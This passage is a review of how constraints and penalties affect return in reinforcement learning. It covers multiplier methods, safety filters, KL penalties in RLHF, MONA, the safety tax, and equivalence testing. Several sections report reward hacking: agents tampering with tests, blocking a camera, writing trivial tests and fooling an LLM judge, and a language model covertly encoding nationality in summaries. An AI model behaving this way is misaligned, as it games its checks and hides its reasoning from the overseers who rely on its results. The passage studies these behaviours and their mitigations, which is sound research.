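A penalty can also be too strong. On the pendulum, TD3 with the projection in the environment hardly ever triggered the filter, yet adding a penalty with w = 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, the same weight lowered A2C's return from −19.5 to −56.1. It also raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce them.

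### Multipliers that overshoot

Lagrangian methods don't block actions but adjust the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where J_c is the measured cost, d is the limit and η is a step size. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it responds late. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, and the cost stays at 45 for five updates, which raises λ by 1. When the cost is back at 25, λ is still at its peak, so the policy goes on becoming more cautious and gives up return that the limit would have allowed. If the cost then settles at 15, λ needs ten updates to fall by 1, and by that time the policy may be about to break the limit again. An experimenter who stops training at a fixed step records whatever point in this cycle the policy has reached.

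*SGPC* (2026) describes severe oscillations of reward and cost in such methods, especially near the edge of the safe set. Calculating the best multiplier exactly at each step wouldn't help, because for a fixed policy it jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out this jump and replaces it with a gradual response. On HASARD, a benchmark of video-game tasks, its method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the cost budget.

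These methods do even worse when the cost limit is zero. Measured cost can't be negative, so λ can never decrease, and *SB-TRPO* notes that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. If λ starts too high, the policy stays too cautious for the rest of training.

Rewarding the agent for staying well below the limit creates a similar problem. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to get past a pond. A modest incentive keeps the robot away from the water's edge, but one that keeps growing with distance can stop it from reaching the goal. The paper's incentive levels off, so the robot gains almost nothing by being safer than it needs to be.

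CPO, which has no running multiplier, can lose return in another way. Whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit and no small update would fix that, CPO reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of reward. *SB-TRPO* gives an example in which the agent can enter a second state with one risky action and one safe, rewarding action. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. But while the agent still sometimes takes the risky action, entering less often also reduces cost, and CPO never raises the probability of entering above its initial value. If that value is one half, the agent gets at most half of the best safe return. The SB-TRPO algorithm requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update (three-quarters in the experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In problems with finitely many states, its idealised version converges to the best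 safe return.

### Algorithms compared at the same limit

When two algorithms stay within the same cost limit on the same task, as TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian did in the first section, the difference between their returns can't be due to the constraint.

*CSPO* provides such comparisons for Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. CSPO adds a correction to the usual multiplier whenever the policy breaks the limit. The correction depends on how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy, so that the policy returns to the limit quickly without overshooting. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and with the PID Lagrangian method, which adjusts the multiplier to damp oscillations. Each cell gives the return, averaged over the middle half of the results from five training runs, with the cost in brackets.

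| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Point-Button | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car-Goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Car-Button | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
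| Half-Cheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) |

On Point-Button, the PID method stayed within the limit but earned 8.8 (86%) less return than CSPO. On Car-Goal, it earned 77% less. On Half-Cheetah, however, the PID method earned more than CSPO, and another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned still more, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, so CSPO lost at least 863 in return. On Ant, the three methods' returns were within about 3% of each other.

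Some of these differences are uncertain, because the margin of error is 475 for PPO-Lagrangian's return on Hopper and 416 for CSPO's on Half-Cheetah. The gap on Point-Button is much larger than its margins of 0.2 and 1.3. CSPO also used different settings for the running and navigation tasks, so better tuning might have improved the other methods' results. That would make CSPO's advantage less impressive, but a loss that tuning can remove isn't due to the constraint either.

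*SB-TRPO* sets the limit to zero and uses harder versions of the navigation tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. None of the algorithms it tests avoided all cost on those tasks, but two can still be compared when one has both a higher return and a lower cost. On Car-Circle, SB-TRPO earned 7.5 at an average cost of 0.28, while CPO earned 0.96 at a cost of 0.98, so it was possible to earn at least 6.5 more than CPO without exceeding its cost. On the Hopper speed-limit task, CPO earned 880 with no recorded cost, while C-TRPO, a variant of CPO designed to keep every update safe, earned 4.2 at practically no cost.

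The paper also reports results for the older algorithms with the limit raised from zero to 15. On Car-Circle and the speed-limit tasks, they became much less safe but earned little more return. This suggests that poor learning was holding down their return more than the limit was. On the harder tasks, their return rose modestly.

Changing a learner's input can also help. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) trained the same kind of Lagrangian learner on three Safety Gym tasks, with and without a learned summary of states and actions as input to its value estimates. With the summary, return was substantially higher and cost was lower.

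None of these comparisons between constrained algorithms includes an unconstrained learner. Markgraf and colleagues also report returns only for filtered learners, and the parking study measured its unfiltered policy in a different environment. Ray and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did include unconstrained learners, but mostly compared them with older constrained algorithms. The newer results therefore show that the PID method lost at least 8.8 in return on Point-Button through poor learning, but not how much return the cost limit itself removed.

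## Whether the measured reward is the intended one

The losses in the previous sections are all losses of measured reward. But a constraint that lowers measured return can still leave the designer better off if it prevents reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward through behaviour the designer does not want. The paper clip example in the first section is such a case.

### When a lower score is a better result

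Suppose a coding agent earns points for passing tests. It can tamper with the tests, which scores 10 and is worth 0 to the designer, or it can write a working program, which scores 8 and is worth 8. If the agent discovers both options, it will tamper. Forbidding tampering lowers its measured return by 2 and raises its intended return by 8.

The subset inequality still applies to each reward separately, and the highest intended return is 8 with or without the rule. The rule helps because the agent chooses its policy by measured reward. Once the rule forbids tampering, the policy with the highest measured return is also the one the designer wants.

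If inflation is the measured return minus the intended return, then

change in intended return = change in measured return − change in inflation

In the example, this is −2 − (−10) = 8. A constraint improves the result only if it lowers inflation by more than it lowers the measured return.

A rule can fail this test by being too narrow or too broad. If the agent has another exploit that scores 9 and is worth 0, forbidding the first exploit lowers measured return by 1 and adds no real value. If the rule also blocks the working program and leaves only a crude one that scores 3 and is worth 3, measured return falls by 7 and real value rises by 3. But if the agent would never have discovered tampering, the broad rule does harm by replacing a program worth 8 with one worth 3.

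### Side effects in a game

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a general-purpose penalty in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward does not depend on green cells, but the experimenters count damage to green patterns as an unwanted side effect.

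Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action a in state s:

λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Q is the best return the agent could still earn on a reward unrelated to the task. Destroying a pattern tends to change how well the agent could achieve many different goals, while an action the agent can easily undo changes this very little. The unrelated reward came from a small network that compressed each view of the game into a single number, so nobody had to specify that green cells matter.

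The table compares AUP with plain PPO.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% |
| Build, with cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

A penalty cannot raise the highest possible game reward, so the gains on two of the tasks must come from better learning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty guided the agent towards useful behaviour. They also address speculation in an earlier paper on SafeLife that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. They reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not necessarily of learned ones.

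On the task with more green cells, AUP lost some reward by protecting them. Whether that was a good tradeoff depends on how much a green pattern is worth, which the experiment does not specify.

The experiment also shows how a penalty can stop an agent from doing useful work. An agent trained with a cruder version, which penalised every difference from the starting state, usually earned no reward on the task with randomly appearing cells. The AUP agent had the same problem, and eventually stopped moving as the experimenters raised λ beyond 0.5.

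### Engagement and learning

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studies tutoring software that earns reward for keeping students engaged, although its designers want students to learn. The method masks any lesson whose prerequisites the student has not mastered. It also uses Lagrange multipliers to limit slow progress, undemanding activities and engagement without learning.

Their simplest test closely resembles the coding example. A useless but engaging activity earns a reward of 1, and a useful lesson earns 0.6. The unconstrained learner chose the useless activity almost every time and earned 0.999, while the constrained learner almost always chose the lesson and earned 0.600.

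They then trained neural networks on simulated students, using lesson structures from two real tutoring platforms, Junyi Academy and XES3G5M. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Platform | Engagement, unconstrained | Engagement, constrained | Mastery gained, unconstrained | Mastery gained, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junyi Academy | 30.21 | 29.27 (−3%) | 0.729 | 0.862 (+18%) |
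| XES3G5M | 34.64 | 32.26 (−7%) | 0.796 | 1.226 (+54%) |

The measured return fell slightly, but the intended outcome improved a lot. Olukola and Rahimi also report that an index of reward hacking fell by 18% and 40%. However, that index multiplies violations by return, so a lower return reduces it even if violations stay the same, and the gain in mastery is therefore better evidence of improvement.

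Even so, the evidence is weak. No real student used the software. The constrained policies met all their cost limits in none of the ten runs for Junyi Academy and two of the ten for XES3G5M, so full compliance might have reduced engagement further. The unconstrained return and costs for XES3G5M match those from a separate simulation with 15 invented concepts, to every digit reported in both tables. Yet the XES3G5M simulation has 14 concepts and different prerequisites. Either the platform's lesson structure made no difference to the unconstrained learner or one of the tables contains an error.

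### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models often have to train on a reward they know is imperfect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to score highly on the reward model, which may badly overrate answers unlike the ones people compared.

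The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the penalised reward as

r = r_θ − λ D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_θ is the reward model's score and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model π and the reference model π_ref. Most RLHF systems still used it in 2026. It works like a budget on drift, with λ as the price.

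The policy that maximises this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r_θ/λ). Suppose the reference model in the coding example tampers with probability 0.001, writes a working program with probability 0.5, and otherwise writes a poor program that scores 4 and is worth 4. The best policy then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Probability of tampering | Measured return | Intended return |
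|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 9.96 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 7.96 | 7.81 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.40 | 6.39 |
| Reference model | 0.1% | 6.01 | 6.00 |

A weak penalty leaves the exploit in place, and a strong one keeps the model from improving much on the reference model. A moderate penalty works well because the reference model rarely tampers and often writes working programs. If the reference model tampered half the time, staying close to it would offer little protection.

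*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the penalty itself forces a trade-off between return and the probability of bad outputs. The best penalised policy gives some probability to every output the reference model might produce, so banning any of them must lower the penalised return. At λ = 1, banning tampering lowers the penalised return by 0.014 but raises the intended return by 0.11.

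### Keeping or removing the penalty

Recent results suggest that the value of the penalty depends on how accurate the reward is. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to summarise online posts. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty greatly improved the results. They then retrained the reward model to give lower scores to the answers it rated most highly, while still predicting people's choices. With this pessimistic reward model, the penalty was unnecessary, and the language model still wrote good summaries even though it drifted far from the reference.

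When a system generated several summaries and chose the highest-scoring one, the pessimistic reward model raised the share of chosen summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%. Neither version used the penalty at that stage, so the gain came from a better reward.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the problem in clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually got worse. They had another language model periodically read the outputs and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Training could then continue for longer and produced better results on those benchmarks. These penalties target exploits directly, whereas the KL penalty discourages all unfamiliar answers,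 including good ones.

If a program can check the answer, as in many maths problems, the measured reward is usually closer to the intended one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the KL penalty slows training and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for such tasks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. It argues that designers should improve the reward instead, because limiting drift does not correct a bad reward.

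Removing the penalty is riskier when a language model does the checking. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school maths problems with another language model as judge. The small model learned to fool the judge, even though the judge had the correct answers, and its true accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by penalising large gradients instead of drift, on the theory that exploits tend to be sensitive, so that a slight change in the answer greatly changes the score. This worked better than the KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory doesn't cover exploits that earn a high score over a broad range of answers.

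Drift in action probabilities can also be the wrong thing to limit, because small changes in these probabilities can add up to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this on simulated control problems. Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in every environment. In glucose monitoring and pandemic control, penalising drift in action probabilities never raised the true reward above the starting policy's. The paper instead recommends penalising drift in how often the agent visits each state (the occupancy measure).

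### Limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan

MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is a training method meant to prevent exploits that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, including reward from an exploit that the action made possible. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up an exploit unless the overseer approves of the setup. MONA isn't strictly a constraint, because it restricts the training signal and leaves every policy available, but like a constraint it can lower measured return while raising intended return.

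In one of their tests, Camera Dropbox, an agent moves boxes on a small grid. Its designers want it to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera and then push in two boxes. The measured reward is 1 for each box, while the intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often each behaviour occurred in the original data. The returns below are calculated from those rates and leave out a small penalty for each step.

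| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended | Measured return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MONA lowered the measured return by 0.91 and raised the intended return by 0.92.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured return but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

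In the remaining test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from that summary. The correct answers in the training data always matched the applicant's nationality, which the model was not supposed to use, and matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for giving the correct answer and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA reached about that level. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary.

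These results depend on good approval ratings. In Camera Dropbox, the ratings came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and designers rarely have such a policy. Heath replaced them with ratings from a learned classifier. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, hardly more than with ordinary training. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have brought back the good behaviour, the exploit, or both.

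Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on actual outcomes can bring reward hacking back. They also expect MONA to exclude some excellent strategies that an overseer would not understand in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. For that reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could still detect and fix.

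### The safety tax

Other research measures whether training a language model to refuse harmful requests makes it worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They made five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One set of answers, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning.

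The table shows, in per cent, accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
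| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 30.9 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Huang and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when a model is trained for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

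Their results for two other models show that accuracy does not fall simply because a model becomes safer. For LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. For DeepSeek-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point, although it also removed fewer harmful answers than it did for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the SafeChain answers came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written anyway.

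### Fine-tuning in sequence is not constrained optimisation

A constrained learner would maximise reasoning accuracy while keeping harmful answers below a limit. Huang and colleagues' safety training instead taught the model to imitate a set of safe answers, and nothing in its objective rewarded the model for staying able to solve maths problems. DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning may also have taught the model to reason less about every question.

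The optimum gap on these tests is probably close to zero. A system that always sent maths and science questions to the original s1.1-32B and harmful ones to the DirectRefusal version would have an average accuracy of 63.4% and give harmful answers to 0.8% of the harmful prompts. Nearly all of the 30.9-point loss is therefore a learning shortfall. A real gap is more likely where harmless and dangerous requests need the same knowledge, as in some areas of chemistry, but the experiment did not test such cases.

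Later work has focused on reducing the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including drawing safety examples from an existing reasoning model and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models worked best in one early comparison of remedies but left a slight loss. The survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The SafeChain paper had reported better reasoning on some benchmarks after safety training, though Huang and colleagues did not find this in their own tests.

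*SAVeR²* (2026) counts a safety tax only if reasoning performance falls below the original model's, a definition that leaves the question open. To improve safety without reducing general ability, its method first fine-tunes the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult training questions and applies reinforcement learning with several automatically checked rewards. This is closer to constrained optimisation because training can reward more than one goal, but comparing a model before and after safety training still measures a difference between trained policies. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same reasoning problems and the same amount of further training, with a limit on harmful answers for only one copy.

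## Whether experiments can detect a small loss of return

Many claims that a constraint does not reduce return rest on three or five training runs per method and a difference that is not statistically significant. Such results are weak evidence, because a small loss would usually go undetected with so few runs. To show that a loss is small, an experimenter has to decide in advance the largest loss that counts as small, then train enough runs to rule out anything larger.

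### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A standard significance test assumes that two methods have the same expected return and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed data unlikely. If the test does not reject it, the methods may have the same expected return, or the experiment may have had too few runs to detect a difference.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah 192 times each. SAC's mean return was higher by 0.93 times the standard deviation between runs of the same algorithm. With five runs of each, a t-test would fail to detect a difference of that size about three times in four.

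Smaller differences in return take many more runs to detect. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability took more than 50 runs per algorithm. If the standard deviation is 5% of the mean return, a difference of that size is a 2.5% loss.

### Runs and episodes

Returns vary for two reasons. Training with a different random seed produces a different policy, and any one policy earns different amounts in different episodes. Let σ_r be the standard deviation between trained policies and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With n training runs and m evaluation episodes for each, the standard error of the mean return is

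√((σ_r² + σ_e²/m)/n)

If σ_r is 5 and σ_e is 20, five runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 2.41. Increasing the episodes to 10,000 per run lowers it only to 2.24, because extra episodes shrink just the second term. Ten runs of 100 episodes each would lower it to 1.70.

An experimenter who treated those 50,000 episodes as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.09, about 24 times too small. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating anything else. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated intervals that accounted for variation between test items but not between runs. The intervals should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but contained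 it only about 53% of the time when runs varied a lot, however many runs there were.

An engineer choosing between two trained policies needs only test episodes. The 4,096 test episodes in the humanoid walking experiment, for example, give a very precise comparison of those particular policies. But showing that a training method loses no return requires more training runs, because the claim covers all the policies the method might produce.

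### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter first fixes an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that will count as no difference. Let D be the constrained method's expected return minus the unconstrained method's. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that D is −δ or lower, and another tries to reject the hypothesis that D is δ or higher. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

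(d + δ)/SE and (d − δ)/SE

The first statistic must be large enough, and the second negative enough, to reject its hypothesis at the 5% level. If the experimenter can reject both hypotheses, they can conclude that D lies between −δ and δ.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −δ and δ. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on one side. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

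The earlier comparison between policies limited to extreme actions and policies with up to nine action levels shows how the two kinds of test differ. The intervals below assume six runs per method. They give the difference in return as a percentage of the second group's return, and a negative value means that the policies limited to extreme actions had the lower return.

| Task | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2%? |
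|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | −43% to +8% | No | Not shown |
| Reacher Easy | −1.9% to +1.3% | No | Yes |
| Walker Walk | +0.8% to +1.3% | Yes | Yes |

A significance test gives the same result on the first two tasks, although the restricted policies might lose two-fifths of the return on one and at most a very small share on the other. On Walker Walk, the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

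A designer who only wants to show that a constraint does little harm to return can drop the second test, since a higher return would be welcome. Krishnamachari calls this a non-inferiority claim, which requires only that the whole interval lie above −δ.

### How many runs an equivalence test needs

Knopov and Shvai began by comparing two methods of training image classifiers, running each twice. They measured how well each classifier's scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods differed by 0.0056, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference extended well beyond that margin, from −0.032 to 0.043. In a simulation with the same amount of variation, two runs per method were enough to certify equivalence only about 3% of the time.

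They derived a formula for the number of runs per method that gives an 80% chance of certifying equivalence when the methods are exactly equal:

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. The first number in brackets comes from the 5% error rate of each test, and the second from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the classifiers, the calculation gave about 12 runs per method after a correction for small samples. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, detecting it would take about 42 runs per method.

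The formula also applies to returns, though returns may vary much more than classifier scores. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs required. If σ is 5% of the mean return, a margin of 5% requires about 17 runs per method and a margin of 2% about 107, before the small-sample correction.

These figures assume that the constraint does not change return. If it lowers return by 1%, showing that the difference is within 2% takes about 309 runs per method, because the true difference is halfway to the limit. If there is no loss, a non-inferiority claim takes somewhat fewer runs, about 77 per method.

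The required number of runs also varies greatly between tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, the unconstrained SAC policies had a standard deviation of 0.8% of their mean return on Point-Goal and 18% on Car-Button. If a constrained learner varied by the same amount, a 2% margin would require a few runs on Point-Goal but about 1,400 on Car-Button. These estimates are rough because each standard deviation comes from three runs, so the true value could easily be half as large or several times larger.

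### Claims based on three or five runs

In the table, σ is 5% of the mean return. The second column is the typical margin of error around the observed difference. The third is the smallest margin for which the experiment has an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the methods are equal.

| Runs per method | 90% interval | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.7% | 15% |
| 5 | ±5.9% | 10% |
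| 10 | ±3.9% | 6.9% |
| 30 | ±2.2% | 3.8% |
| 108 | ±1.1% | 2.0% |

The figure of 15% for three runs is only approximate, since Knopov and Shvai advise against relying on the formula below five.

Oh and colleagues reported that their filtered car matched SAC on the Goal task, with five runs of each method. If returns varied by 5% between runs, a loss of nearly 6% would be possible even if the averages were identical. The result is therefore good evidence against a large loss but little evidence for or against a loss of 2%.

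Knopov and Shvai also tested what happens with few runs when two methods perform similarly. They compared small image classifiers that differed only in their optimiser or only in their activation function. Ten matched pairs of runs were enough to certify that the two methods in each comparison were equivalent to within 0.01. Of all possible subsets of two, three or five pairs, only 2% to 9% were enough to certify equivalence.

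Rare failures can cause the opposite problem, where a small experiment appears to show equivalence despite a real loss. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) found that about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs would include no such failures about 60% of the time. Suppose that 5% of constrained runs earn nothing and the others match the unconstrained learner almost exactly. The constraint then lowers the expected return by 5%, but five runs have a 77% chance of containing no failure. If none fails, the interval would be very narrow and centred near zero, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the loss is below 2%.

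Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. But more runs can take a lot of computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. An experimenter who cannot do enough runs for a small margin can still report the interval and state how large a loss it leaves possible.

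### When pairing helps

Experimenters can reduce the number of runs needed by pairing each constrained result with an unconstrained one and analysing the differences within pairs. If paired results have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs per method by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, the 107 runs per method in the earlier example become about 11 pairs, or 13 after the small-sample correction.

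A correlation this high is plausible when an experimenter tests the same trained policy from the same starting states with and without a safety filter. A policy that trained badly does badly both times, so most of the variation between runs cancels when the two returns are compared. Supporting a general claim about filtering would still require about 11 separately trained policies, each tested both ways.

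*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a question unrelated to safety. It tested whether robot policies perform as well when they compute each movement in one step as when they use several. Each comparison used the same trained policy and starting conditions, with a margin of 3 percentage points on success rates and an equivalent margin for one other score. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalence, six showed a difference and seven were inconclusive. On real robots, one policy succeeded in 79.0% of 400 trials with several steps and 78.5% of 400 trials with one step, but even this many trials did not establish equivalence, because the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +4.0 points, beyond the 3-point margin.

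Pairing is much less reliable when the constraint applies during training, because the experimenter has to train two policies. Patterson and colleagues point out that even the first starting state may differ under a single shared random seed if the two networks differ in size, because they draw different numbers of random values when they are initialized. They recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment, which gives both learners the same starting states. But the learners still collect different data once their policies choose different actions.

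In Knopov and Shvai's two classifier comparisons, runs with the same seed had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. With only ten pairs, these values may be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that sharing seeds helped. If the true correlations are negative, pairing would increase the number of runs needed. An experimenter should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot study before relying on pairing to reduce the number of runs.

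### Choosing what to measure

The choice of measure affects how small a loss an experiment can detect. Success rate is easy to understand but records only whether each episode succeeded. For two policies that succeed 90% of the time, ruling out a loss of more than 3 points takes about 1,700 unpaired trials of each. At a success rate of 99%, it takes only about 190, because the results vary less. But when nearly every episode succeeds, success rate can miss real differences. The cart whose filter underestimated its braking power reached its target every time, but the trip took 22% longer.

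Measuring time to completion would reveal that delay, but failed episodes have no completion time. Leaving them out makes a policy that fails from difficult starting states look better than it is, so an experimenter can assign each failure the maximum time allowed. That limit must be long. Patterson and colleagues found that a cutoff of 200 steps on Mountain Car, a standard test problem, made an algorithm look better and less variable than a cutoff of 10,000 did.

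A dense return, which adds up rewards from every step, can reveal smaller differences than either measure. The drone's return, for example, fell slightly whenever it drifted from its path. But the experimenter has to work out what a given change in return means in practice, or the margin will be arbitrary.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarizing results from many tasks. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. It varies much less than the median, which many researchers had used. On a set of 26 Atari games, the medians of two groups of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by up to 20%.

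But the interquartile mean can hide a loss confined to a few tasks. If eight tasks each score 1 and a constraint halves the return on one of them without affecting the others, the mean falls by 6%, while the interquartile mean stays at 1. The interquartile mean can also discard the rare failed runs described above, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution when using it on a single task.

When a filter acts on a finished policy, the experimenter can measure the loss using only the steps the filter corrects. By the performance difference lemma, a filter that corrects 1% of steps and gives up an advantage of 0.2 each time lowers return by 0.2 when γ is 0.99. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 20, comparing 10,000 unpaired episodes with and without the filter gives an interval of ±0.47, which is too wide to detect this loss.

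In a simulator, the experimenter could instead restart from 300 of the corrected steps, try both actions at each, and let the original policy finish each episode. If the differences in return have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average is accurate to about ±0.04, which puts the loss between 0.16 and 0.24. This method can't compare two separately trained policies, and it is unsuitable for a real robot because the original policy has to finish each episode without its filter.

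### Stopping early

Trials on real robots are slow, so experimenters often want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running an ordinary statistical test after every trial makes false positives more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequential test that avoids this problem by spreading the permitted error rate over a planned maximum number of trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

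In one towel-folding experiment, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. The sequential test would have detected the difference after about 20 trials of each. In another experiment, where the success rates were 68% and 76%, the test reached no decision after 100 trials of each.

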